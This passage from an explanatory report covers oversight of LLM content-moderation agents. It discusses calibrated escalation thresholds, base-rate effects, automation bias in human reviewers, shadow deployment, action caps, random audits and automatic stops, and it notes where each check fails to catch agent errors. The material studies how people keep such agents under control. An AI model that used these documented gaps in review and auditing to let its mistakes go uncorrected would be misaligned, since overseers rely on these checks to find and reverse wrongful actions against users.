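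One success doesn't show whether the separate task, the different model or the access to raw results was responsible. The arrangement also introduces a risk that the director may never see a finding the critic wrongly dismisses.

A team can also limit the damage from errors that get past every check. Sotiropoulos recommends rate limits and separation between agents, and OWASP notes that a rate limit gives people more time to notice harmful actions but doesn't prevent them. A cap of 50 actions a day on a new rule would reduce the 450 daily mistakes in the Osprey example to at most 50. During a real spam attack, the same cap would leave most of the spam in place until a person raised the cap.

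Each case file in ROOST's design links to the comments and accounts the agent used as evidence. A reviewer can open the links to check that the records exist and that the agent described them correctly, which should expose invented evidence quickly. The links are much less useful for finding what the agent left out. For that, the case file would also have to list where the agent searched and which sources it didn't consult, such as the pupils' profiles.

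The links would be more useful if rules, labels and taxonomy entries had them too. When a reviewer finds that the 26 accounts belong to a school, the team needs to withdraw the rule drafted from that case, correct the labels and delete the record that ties the accounts together. Without links back to the case, the team would have to find each of these by hand.

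## Whether an agent can tell which cases to pass on

Escalation protects users from a production agent's mistakes only if the agent is less confident in the cases it would get wrong and the team has set the confidence threshold correctly.

### Missing evidence and uncertain reasoning

Shen and colleagues want agents to separate "grounded evidence", which concerns whether the facts are complete and consistent, from "LLM uncertainty", which concerns how the model interprets them. They warn that an agent that confuses the two will be "confidently wrong in ways that are hard to catch".

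Suppose a comment links to an unfamiliar trading site, and the service that stores device records is down, so the agent can't check whether the author shares a device with known spammers. The evidence is incomplete, and someone has to fetch the records or wait for them. The evidence could also conflict, for example if one database gives the account's age as two days and another as nine years.

Now suppose every record loads and the comment reads, "Brilliant site, only took them a week to empty my account." The model has all the evidence but still has to classify the comment as an advertisement or sarcasm. More data would help little, but a person would probably understand the comment in seconds.

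The more dangerous cases are those in which the model is confident but lacks key evidence. Two friends arrange to have dinner, and one later writes to the other, "I know where you live, see you at six." If the agent's tools retrieve only that line, the model might put the probability of a threat at 0.99. Nothing in the line suggests that context is missing, so the score stays high.

Raising the threshold wouldn't reliably catch this case. The team needs a separate check, written in ordinary code, that lists the evidence each type of decision requires and escalates the case if any of it is missing, whatever the model's score. For threats, the list would include the preceding messages. The check covers only gaps somebody has anticipated, so it would have missed the school pupils' profiles.

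### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an action is correct, *W* the cost of a wrongful action and *R* the cost of a review. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − *p*) × *W*. If it escalates, the platform pays *R*. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right and answers at once. The agent should then act alone when

(1 − *p*) × *W* < *R*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *R*/*W*.

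If a review costs 2 and a wrongful ban costs 200, *p* must exceed 0.99. If the action only hides a comment and a mistake costs 20, *p* must exceed 0.9.

Somebody has to decide whose losses count. If a platform counted only its own, it might set the loss from a wrongful ban at 10 instead of 200, and the rule would then let the agent ban people at any probability above 0.8.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch only a share *c* of the agent's wrongful actions, a review prevents less harm, and the threshold becomes 1 − *R*/(*cW*). If they catch half, the threshold for bans falls from 0.99 to 0.98, even though the agent is no more accurate.

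Delay lowers the threshold further if the content is harmful. Suppose an account is sending links that steal passwords, and leaving it open until someone reviews it causes a loss of *D* = 50. The expected loss from escalation is then *R* + *pD*, and the threshold becomes (*W* − *R*)/(*W* + *D*), or about 0.79. A team that doesn't want to ban people on such weak evidence could let the agent suspend the account for an hour while a reviewer looks. A wrongful suspension does much less harm than a wrongful ban, so a lower threshold is easier to justify.

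### Whether a score of 0.99 means 99%

The rule requires a true probability, and a model's confidence score often isn't one. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is correct, so that about 99 of every 100 decisions with a score of 0.99 are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping decisions with similar scores and averaging the gaps between each group's average score and its accuracy.

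*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 English items from seven public safety tests, half of them harmful. All six were overconfident, with calibration errors between 12.6 and 36.8 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones, although its calibration error was among the lowest.

Temperature scaling makes scores less extreme. It converts each score to log-odds, divides the log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled examples, and converts the result back to a score. The best constant ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 across models, so an original score of 0.99 would become about 0.85 for the model with the lowest constant and 0.62 for the model with the highest. The correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

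However, temperature scaling leaves the cases in the same order. If a model gives its wrong answers the same high scores as its right ones, the correction lowers both, and no threshold can separate them. Hu tested the ordering by setting aside the least confident half of the items, as if for human review, and measuring the error rate in the other half. For the best model, Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. For OLMo it fell only from about 32% to 24.7%.

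With the invented costs above, an average error rate of 4.4% might be acceptable for hiding comments, but it is more than four times the limit for bans. These models are fairly small (7 to 32 billion parameters), and larger ones may do better.

Hu also tested four guard models, which are built specifically for moderation. They raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

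A team also has to choose which confidence score to use. For every general-purpose model in Hu's study, the confidence stated in words or numbers was better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer. The probabilities were better for ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong, but some providers hide them, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4-mini.

Small changes to a prompt can make an old threshold unsafe. Hu changed the prompt for four models on three of the tests. Rewording the policy reversed whether over-flagging or under-flagging was the more common error in one of the 12 model-test combinations, and swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed it in four. Replacing the model may matter at least as much. In the labelling study that Kath and colleagues cite, Zhang linked over-flagging to safety training and under-flagging to training data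 in which most examples were harmless. A team should therefore recheck its thresholds whenever it edits a playbook or changes models.

### Why rare violations defeat impressive accuracy

Suppose a detector catches 99% of violations (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of harmless comments (its specificity). A platform runs it on a million comments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are violations. The detector finds 990 of them but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless comments. Only 990 of its 10,980 alerts, about 9%, are correct.

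The same detector looks excellent on a test in which half of the items are harmful:

| Share of items that are violations | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

Hu's balanced test therefore can't supply a threshold for a live platform, even after temperature scaling. If 0.1% of comments are harmful, 99% of alerts will be correct only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about one harmless comment in 100,000.

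Real violations can be about that rare. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, drawn from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. On average across languages, 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate speech. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the languages. GPT-5.1, tested without task-specific examples, achieved high recall only with very low precision.

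Many of the mistakes were on tweets that were offensive but didn't attack a protected group. They made up 38% of the tweets whose hate scores were in the top 0.5%. Raising the threshold doesn't remove these mistakes, because the models score the offensive tweets as highly as the hateful ones.

The scores were still useful for ordering a queue. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. At a prevalence of 0.29%, roughly one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful. A reviewer working through the group would find hate speech about 15 times as often as in a random sample, but an agent that removed the whole group would be wrong about 95% of the time. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend that models rank the content and people make the decisions.

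A production agent usually receives cases that earlier filters have flagged, so violations are more common in its queue. If filtering raised their share to 10%, the detector in the table would be right in 92% of its alerts. That figure is optimistic, because the harmless comments that filters flag tend to look harmful, and the agent may misjudge them for the same reason. Hate speech is an especially hard category, whereas an agent that only hides comments with links to known fraudulent sites has much clearer evidence.

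### Languages other than English

Tonneau and colleagues found that detection was particularly poor in non-European languages. The models did better in several other European languages than in English.

Confidence scores may also be less reliable outside English. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which measured calibration in eight model families and more than 100 languages, reports that LLaMA3 had an average calibration error of 4.6% in English and 23.1% in other languages. Aya, a model family designed to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English. The study didn't test moderation, but a team has little reason to assume a threshold set on English comments will work in Tamil or Swahili.

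An average over all languages can hide the problem, as it could in Meta's tests. If 90% of an agent's actions are on English comments and 99.5% of those actions are correct, the agent meets the 99% target for bans even if only 94.5% of its other actions are correct.

*Beyond the Final Layer* found more reliable confidence signals in the models' intermediate layers, the stages of calculation before the final answer. Using these signals requires access to those layers, which commercial services rarely provide. A team that relies on such a service can set a separate threshold for each language, or escalate every case in languages where it has too few labelled examples.

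### Predicting when the model is wrong

A team can combine several scores instead of relying on one. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model, which they call a meta-model, to estimate whether a language model's moderation verdict was correct. Most of them work at Zefr, which assesses online content for advertisers.

The language model answers "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". With the last two answers, a team could send cases with missing facts to senior reviewers and cases that expose gaps in the policy to its policy staff. This still depends on the model detecting that something is missing, which it wouldn't do with the missing dinner messages.

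The meta-model uses three groups of predictors: how the language model spread its probability over the possible answers, including how far the leading answer was ahead of the next; the confidence the language model stated; and whether it called the case inconclusive. Bachar and colleagues also tried signals from step-by-step reasoning but dropped them, because asking for reasoning inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration. Agents may have the same problem, since they normally reason through many steps before reaching a verdict.

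They tested the method on two datasets:

- 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, with seven language models.
- 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for violent content, drugs and children's content, with nine language models.

The meta-model was compared with three simple measures, each based only on the answer probabilities. On the texts, it had a lower expected cost than the best simple measure for all seven models. The largest saving was for GPT-4o-mini, where the expected cost fell 71%, from $132 to $38, and escalations fell from 331 to 148.

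The 71% figure overstates the saving because the cost formula counts avoided harm twice. The formula adds the cost of each review and each error that gets through, but it also subtracts the cost of every error that a reviewer catches. The published scores are enough to estimate how many errors each method caught among about 900 test cases and to recalculate the costs without that subtraction. The table gives these costs in units of one review, first at Bachar and colleagues' own cost ratio and then with an error that costs as much as 100 reviews.

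| Method, with GPT-4o-mini | Escalations | Errors caught, of 150 | Cost at the published ratio | Cost if an error costs 100 reviews |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | 234 | 15,000 |
| Best simple measure | 331 | 117 | 383 | 3,631 |
| Meta-model | 148 | 105 | 218 | 4,648 |

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 0.64 of the cost of an error. At this published ratio, the meta-model costs 43% less than the simple measure but only 7% less than trusting every verdict, because a review costs so much relative to an error. By the cost rule, an agent should then act whenever its verdict has a probability above 0.36 of being right. The cost of an error is based on the business a company loses when customers leave, so it doesn't include what a wrongly banned user loses.

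If an error costs as much as 100 reviews, the simple measure is cheaper because it catches 12 more errors. A team with these costs would escalate more cases under either method, and the meta-model might then do better, since it ranked GPT-4o-mini's errors more accurately. For GPT-4o, it ranked errors hardly better than the simple measures did.

On videos, costs fell by 41% for GPT-4o-mini under the published formula, but the Qwen and Llama models showed little or no gain. The cost also fell with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, although the meta-model was worse at ranking errors than the simple measures were. The meta-model escalated only 20 cases there, so reviewers could have caught at most 20 of the 45 errors.

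The method needs labelled examples, and Bachar and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed costs ignore differences in severity and reviewers' expertise. Their tests also fixed the number of errors in each dataset, so the estimated probabilities might not hold for live traffic. An analysis of how costs change with the price of a review is inconclusive because several of its figures don't match the stated formula.

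### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, choose the threshold from labelled examples in a way that limits how often the model will disagree with people. Their method was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 and has four steps:

1. People label a few hundred cases (500 in the main tests), and the model gives a verdict and a confidence score for each.
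2. Starting with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, the team counts how often the model disagreed with people in the cases above it.
3. A small sample may be lucky, so the team calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count.
4. The team lowers the threshold in steps for as long as this upper limit stays within the target, and keeps the last threshold that passed.

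The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the model will agree with people in at least 1 − *α* of the cases it decides, where *α* is the target disagreement rate and *δ* is the permitted chance of failure. For a target of 99% agreement and a 10% chance of failure, the team would need about 230 labelled cases above the threshold with no disagreements. A target of 99.9% would take about 2,300.

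Jung and colleagues tested the method on a different task, in which models judged which of two summaries or chatbot answers people would prefer. The models ran in a cascade, starting with the cheapest. For summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with people's preferences, the system decided 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. When the system instead treated GPT-4's confidence as accurate, it decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of trials.

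A stricter target leaves more cases for people. In one test on chatbot answers, the models decided 91.4% of cases at a target of 75% agreement, but only 31.8% at a target of 90%. These shares may not carry over to moderation, which has clearer rules than questions of taste, but a target of 99% could still leave an agent with few cases to decide.

The guarantee also applies to the average across all cases above the threshold, so an agent can meet it while being nearly perfect on obvious spam and poor on cases just above the threshold. The cost rule instead requires a high probability for each action. Like Meta's comparison with its most experienced reviewers, the guarantee measures agreement with people, who may share a mistake.

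### When abuse patterns change

The guarantee applies only when the labelled examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. But Shen and colleagues report that abuse signals now change in near-real time as abusers adapt to avoid detection.

Suppose trading scams often contain the phrase "ask me about my mentor", and nearly all the labelled comments with that phrase are fraudulent. Then a comedian turns it into a catchphrase, and thousands of fans post it. The agent may still give their comments a score of 0.99, because the words are the same. It would then wrongly hide them without escalating any.

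A threshold can fail when the share of violations changes, even if the content looks the same. During a spam attack, 10% of the comments in an agent's queue might be violations, and the detector described earlier would be right in 92% of its alerts. If the spammers gave up and the share fell to 1%, it would be right in only half of them. Wrongful actions per 1,000 comments would barely change, from 9 to about 10, but violations removed would fall from 99 to 10, which might no longer be enough to justify automatic action.

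Jung and colleagues tested their method on changed data by setting thresholds with answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of trials. That is encouraging, but nobody in the test was trying to defeat the system. Spammers can post many versions of a message, see which ones survive and send more of those.

Reviewers produce fresh labels for the escalated cases as part of their normal work, but those cases are all below the threshold, so the labels don't show how often the agent is wrong above it. Someone also has to check a random sample of the cases in which the agent acted, as Shen and colleagues propose.

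An agent that operates in 20 languages would need at least 4,600 labelled cases to support a separate 99% guarantee in each one. Reviewing them would take about 300 hours at four minutes a case, and the team would have to repeat the work whenever patterns changed. Between reviews, the team could limit the risk from outdated thresholds by giving each one an expiry date, after which the agent would escalate every case until someone had checked a new sample.

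## Whether human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes

The containment argument assumes that human reviewers will stop a substantial share of the agents' mistakes. But reviewers often read an agent's account of a case before forming their own view, and in several experiments, people with AI help spotted fewer of the AI's errors than people working alone.

### How an assistant agent helps and misleads

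Suppose users report a channel with 400 videos for harassing a local councillor. A reviewer working alone might watch a few videos, search the comments and look up the policy. An assistant agent could read every transcript, list 11 passages about the councillor and put the relevant policy clause beside each one. Kath and colleagues call this cognitive support and expect it to make enforcement faster and more consistent.

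Suggestions can also reduce human biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between consumers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Those working without suggestions tended to favour the more powerful side. Others saw suggestions that the researchers had based on real moderators' judgements but presented as AI output. These suggestions reduced most of the biases, but introduced one and amplified another. The researchers designed the suggestions to be good, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice labelled as AI, but a real model's advice could be worse.

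This help can also mislead reviewers. The list of 11 passages may omit one in which the speaker reads out the councillor's street without naming her. Showing the agent's verdict as soon as the case opens can lead the reviewer to confirm it instead of weighing the evidence afresh. A fluent rationale can make a weak case look strong, because a language model can write an equally confident paragraph for either verdict.

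### Why reviewers agree too readily

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by banning an account because the agent wrongly recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as with the councillor's street.

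Reviewers working through a queue have little time to check each of an agent's suggestions, and most suggestions are correct. Professional moderators at Snapchat spent an average of 18 seconds on each short text post in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, a 2024 study by Calabrese, Neves and colleagues. At that speed, a moderator would review about 1,400 posts in a seven-hour shift. On the video dataset that Bachar and colleagues used, language models were right in roughly 80–90% of cases, so a reviewer who checks every suggestion will usually find nothing wrong.

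Suppose an agent suggests verdicts in 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time. A more careful reviewer catches 25 of the errors but wrongly overrules 2% of the 950 correct suggestions, which adds 19 new errors. The careful reviewer makes 44 errors in total, for an accuracy of 95.6%, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy could hardly tell the two reviewers apart.

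The agent's help may still be worthwhile. If the careful reviewer would have made 100 errors alone, working with the agent cuts that number by more than half. But in 1,000 reviews, the reviewer removes only six of the errors the agent would have made alone.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people accept wrong suggestions. They planted errors in figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' emissions tables, then asked 2,784 online workers to check the figures. The workers caught 82% of the garbled numbers but only 31% of the errors that broke the task's written rules. A moderation agent's mistakes often concern a written rule too, so human reviewers may be especially likely to miss them.

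Participants also corrected fewer errors when they had to type in the right value themselves. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they also overruled fewer correct suggestions. Still, if a moderator can accept a suggestion with one click but must write a justification to reject it, more wrong suggestions will probably get through. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, although the bonus was only 75 pence.

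### What people do when the AI is wrong

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

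Those 280 sentences resemble the cases a production agent escalates. If the assistant agent runs on the same model, its suggested verdicts will be least reliable on these escalated cases, where reviewers most need help.

Jain and colleagues then compared nine forms of help with no help, using separate groups of about 72 people each. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences with five of these forms and without help.

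| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| The AI's verdict alone | Significantly higher | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Significantly lower |
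| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No significant change | No significant change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of AI assistance that helped reviewers when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The fullest assistance helped reviewers most when the AI was right, but it also misled them most when the AI was wrong. Showing reviewers the AI's verdict was harmful mainly when it came with a rationale or a confidence score, which is how an assistant agent would naturally present it.

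The quotations came word for word from web pages, so people could judge them directly. An agent's summary of an account's history is a paraphrase and may be less safe. The closest equivalent to the successful design in moderation would show reviewers the original comments and account records, without a verdict.

People added something the AI lacked when they decided only the sentences it was not confident about. Combining the majority vote of these evidence-assisted people with the AI's decisions on the other sentences brought accuracy across all the sentences to 91.3%.

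Later results are less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about topics such as deception, bias and unsafe plans by AI agents. They took the most common answer among three people, with and without AI help. In one form of help, Anthropic's Sonnet model gave up to three possible answers in random order, with short reasons. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones and usually answered them.

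| | No help | Sonnet's three answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Accuracy on questions the model got wrong | 36.7% for Sonnet, 36.2% for Gemini | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Accuracy on detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The comparison is observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop in corrections. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and the right one appeared beside it, people chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about deception and 16% on another about values. The researchers had hidden the ranking and the model's confidence, so people probably weren't simply deferring to the top answer.

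People may also have limited room to improve on a strong model. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and combining human and AI judgements raised accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over the AI alone.

### Professional moderators

Most of the people in these experiments were not moderators. The clear exception is a study at Snapchat, in which Calabrese and colleagues had 25 experienced moderators judge 2,400 posts each for hate speech. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the general policy rule, and a third with the important words highlighted and labelled, for example as the target of an insult.

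Highlighting saved moderators 1.34 seconds a post, or 7.4%, while the general rule saved no time. One post in ten was harmless and another one in ten had a wrong explanation, but moderators' accuracy didn't change significantly even on those posts. By contrast, an earlier study that Calabrese and colleagues cite found that wrong explanations could change crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

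Training may therefore protect moderators from bad advice, but the result doesn't transfer easily to an assistant agent. The explanations came from a human-annotated dataset rather than a language model. The moderators could also read the whole post in a few seconds, whereas checking a case file on 31 linked accounts might take 20 minutes. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. Experienced moderators would probably catch a misquoted comment when the original is on the screen, but miss a wrongly linked account when they have to search for the evidence.

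### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Jain and colleagues' experiment gives the best support to showing reviewers evidence while withholding the AI's verdict, but the benefit may fade as people gain experience. In a later round, the same pool of workers had improved to 82.7% accuracy without help, and quoted evidence no longer raised their accuracy on the difficult sentences. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. A design that helps new reviewers could therefore hinder experienced ones.

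Changing how reviewers see the analysis may not be enough to help them catch an agent's mistakes. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that when people used an AI's predictions about income and reoffending, extra analysis from a language model didn't significantly change their accuracy or their reliance on the predictions, whether the analysis appeared step by step or all at once.

The evidence is mixed on whether showing reviewers arguments for and against several options helps. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the provision of German law each one broke. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose more accurately than those who saw a single suggestion with a reason. People were faster with the single suggestion when it was right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment,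 opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

A team can also ask reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the agent's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research from outside moderation showing that this reduces over-reliance. If reviewers work unaided until they record a verdict, the team loses much of the time that assistance saves. In the invented queue of 8,000 hard cases, assistance cut the time per case from seven minutes to just under four and a half. Having reviewers decide one case in ten unaided would add about 35 hours a day. The team would learn how often the agent's suggestion changes a verdict, and could check whether the changes were improvements.

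Test cases in which the agent's suggestion is deliberately wrong measure how many errors a reviewer catches, but they may do little to make reviewers more alert. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, half of the participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and the other half saw three correct ones, but both groups later caught errors at about the same rate. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors they missed might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

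A second reviewer helps most if they judge independently. When people given quoted evidence judged the 280 difficult sentences, a single person was right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote of about six people 84.5%. But Shi and colleagues' groups of three missed most of the model's errors after seeing its answers. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion. The second reviewer should therefore see the original evidence but not the agent's verdict or the first reviewer's decision.

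Smaller caseloads are the remedy with the weakest direct evidence. Beck and colleagues found that people who took longer accepted fewer wrong suggestions, after adjusting for age, attitudes to AI and other differences. But they also rejected more correct ones, and without those adjustments, the correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Nobody assigned people to work slowly, so the extra time may not have caused the difference. Moving from 18 seconds a post to a minute would also require more than three times as many reviewers.

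In an older approach, people set limits on the model before a review queue forms. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 online workers to choose keywords that marked where a moderation model could be trusted. The model could then flag a comment only if it contained one of those keywords. For example, "you" was a useful keyword for Wikipedia comments because the model was good at telling whether the word was part of a personal attack.

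These rules made the model's decisions more precise than when it worked alone. On Reddit comments, which differed from the model's training data, the rules and model together did not outperform keyword rules that people wrote without the model. As with a playbook for a production agent, people decide in advance where the model may act. This avoids automation bias in individual cases, but people can still trust the model in the wrong places. A list of the words the model relied on most led some participants to choose worse rules.

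### A harder queue and fewer people who know it

Automation also changes the mix of cases that the remaining reviewers see. In the invented queue, 60% of cases took two minutes and 40% took seven, so a reviewer working through that mix would decide about 105 cases in a seven-hour shift, 42 of them hard. If software handles the easy cases, the reviewer decides 60 hard cases in the same shift, or 96 if an assistant agent shortens the time each one takes. If a tenth of the hard cases showed graphic violence or abuse, a reviewer with the assistant agent would see nearly ten of these a day, up from about four before automation.

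Automation can still spare people some disturbing material, as the Oversight Board argues, so total exposure may fall while each remaining reviewer sees more. Limiting the number of distressing cases per shift would reduce each reviewer's exposure, but it would use up some of the hours that automation saved.

Platforms may be tempted to use those hours for more cases. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) reports on workshops with trust-and-safety experts. One of them, a child-safety specialist, said workloads were sometimes growing by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. That is one person's account, but a team in that position is unlikely to give reviewers more time for each decision.

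Hard cases are also difficult to audit. Kath and colleagues cite a study in which people agreed only moderately about whether subtly toxic statements were harmful. When a reviewer overrules an agent on such a case, a supervisor may be unable to say with confidence which was right.

Auditing also takes skill, and the reviewers who remain may lose it. Jain and colleagues' unaided workers improved between rounds, probably because of practice, although weaker participants may also have dropped out. New reviewers who mostly approve an agent's suggestions get less of that practice. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on office tasks in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

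Staff cuts like Meta's make the skill even scarcer. One precaution is to keep sending people some easy cases without the agent's suggestion. In the invented queue, reviewing 5% of the 12,000 easy cases would take about 20 hours of reviewers' time a day. New reviewers would learn the ordinary policy before its exceptions, and all reviewers would get a break from the worst material. Their verdicts could also reveal mistakes in cases the agent would have confidently settled.

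## How mistakes are tested for, found and reversed

Thresholds and human reviewers both let some mistakes through, so the harm depends partly on how many wrongful actions build up before anyone notices. A simple estimate is:

wrongful actions accumulated = actions per day × error rate × days until detection

A production agent that takes 12,000 actions a day with an error rate of 1% takes 120 wrongful actions a day, or 360 if the fault goes unnoticed for three days. Testing before launch lowers the error rate, limits on a new agent reduce the number of actions, and audits shorten the time to detection. The total stays at 360 only if the team stops the agent as soon as it notices the fault. If the agent runs for another day while the team finds the cause, the total rises to 480. A team should also keep separate totals for hidden comments and bans, because this calculation treats them as equal.

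### Backtesting and shadow mode

In a backtest, a team runs the agent on past cases whose correct outcomes are known. This catches common faults, such as a misread policy or a threshold that is much too low. Pereira explains that DoorDash backtests the workflows it calls moderation agents by running a whole workflow or a single step on historical data. People mark each result as correct or incorrect, and the platform calculates performance measures from their marks. Checking single steps can expose an error that the final verdict hides, as in Microsoft's shutdown case.

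These tests are limited in size because people have to mark the examples. DoorDash usually stops at about 1,000 because, Pereira says, when it tried more, people "would just answer with anything". A random sample of 1,000 has a 95% chance of including a fault that affects 0.3% of cases, but only a 63% chance of including one that affects 0.1%. At 12,000 actions a day, the rarer fault would still harm about 12 people daily.

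Backtesting also misses anything that has changed since the team collected the cases. *Shadow deployment*, part of the documentation for the rules engine ezrules, gives seasonal patterns, shifts in data quality and new types of transaction as examples. Shadow mode addresses this by running the new rule or agent on live data without letting it act.

ezrules runs every event through both the live rules and the shadow rules, but returns only the live result and logs the shadow result. If the shadow evaluation fails, the engine suppresses the error to protect live traffic. A team therefore also has to count missing shadow results, or it could mistake a crash for an event that matched no rule.

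An agent needs more isolation than a rule because it uses tools. Its shadow version should read real records, but its `hide_comment` tool should only log the request. Any links it creates between accounts should go into a separate store, where the live agents can't use them.

Shadow mode can expose missing data, an unexpected number of proposed actions, and disagreements with moderators. It can't show how people will respond once the agent starts acting, because until then spammers have nothing to adapt to and users have nothing to appeal.

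### Limited releases and hourly caps

The next step is to let the agent act on a small share of traffic while the old process handles the rest. At 1% of traffic, the agent would take 120 actions a day instead of 12,000, and an error rate of 1% would produce three or four wrongful actions in three days. One person could check all 120 in eight hours, at four minutes each. This stage also catches faults in the enforcement tools, such as a request that hides a whole thread instead of one comment.

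A release to 1% of traffic may include few cases in less common languages. It can also miss faults that appear only under full load, such as timeouts in the service that stores device records. If the team selects the 1% by picking comments at random, it will split spam rings between the old process and the new one. Picking whole accounts at least treats each user consistently. Picking one country leaves most languages untested.

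After the full release, a cap on actions per hour limits the damage from sudden failures. The agent's 12,000 daily actions average 500 an hour, so a cap of 1,000 leaves room for busy periods. If a comedian's catchphrase makes 10,000 harmless comments an hour look like spam, the agent can hide at most 1,000 of them an hour. The cap has no effect on a steady 1% error rate at normal volume.

The team must also decide what happens to cases above the cap. Sending 9,000 extra cases an hour to reviewers would swamp them, so for minor spam it may be better to leave the comments up and alert an engineer. A separate, much lower cap on actions against long-standing accounts could reveal a fault that barely changes the total number of actions.

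### Random audits and automatic stops

In a random audit, people re-examine a sample of the agent's actions. If a fault affects a share *f* of actions, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no example of it is (1 − *f*)^*n*. For a fault that affects 0.5% of actions, a 95% chance of including at least one example requires

0.995^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

The team therefore needs to audit 598 actions, which takes about 40 hours at four minutes each. At 200 a day, the audit will take three days, and the fault will produce about 180 wrongful actions in that time.

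Auditors may miss an error even when it is in the sample. If they recognise only half of the errors they see, the sample has to grow to about 1,200 items for a 95% chance of spotting one. A single error may also look like an isolated slip, and a 95% chance of including at least three examples of the same fault requires about 1,260 items. A fault that affects one action in 10,000 would need a sample of nearly 30,000, more than two days of the agent's work. For rare but serious mistakes, a team would do better to check every action of the riskiest type, such as bans of established accounts.

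To find violations the agent missed, the team has to sample the cases it cleared and some content that nobody flagged, because an audit of actions covers only the content the agent acted on.

An automatic stop removes the agent's permission to act when a measurement crosses a limit, even if nobody is at work. Suppose a team audits 200 actions a day, normally finds two errors, and stops the agent if it finds six or more. Chance alone would trigger the stop about once in two months. If the error rate jumped from 1% to 4%, the stop would have about an 80% chance of triggering on the first day. But if the rate only doubled to 2%, the daily chance would be about 21%, and the agent would run for nearly five days on average, taking 240 wrongful actions a day. Lowering the limit to three errors would catch the doubling sooner but also stop the agent on about a third of normal days.

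A stop that compares the agent with its past performance won't catch a fault that has been there since launch. Spammers could also trigger a stop by posting many borderline comments, then post their advertisements while the agent is off.

Some systems switch to a substitute instead of stopping. Pereira says DoorDash teams can choose a fallback prompt for when a model is unavailable. This keeps a chat service running, but the substitute may make different mistakes, so a team should backtest it as thoroughly as the main model.

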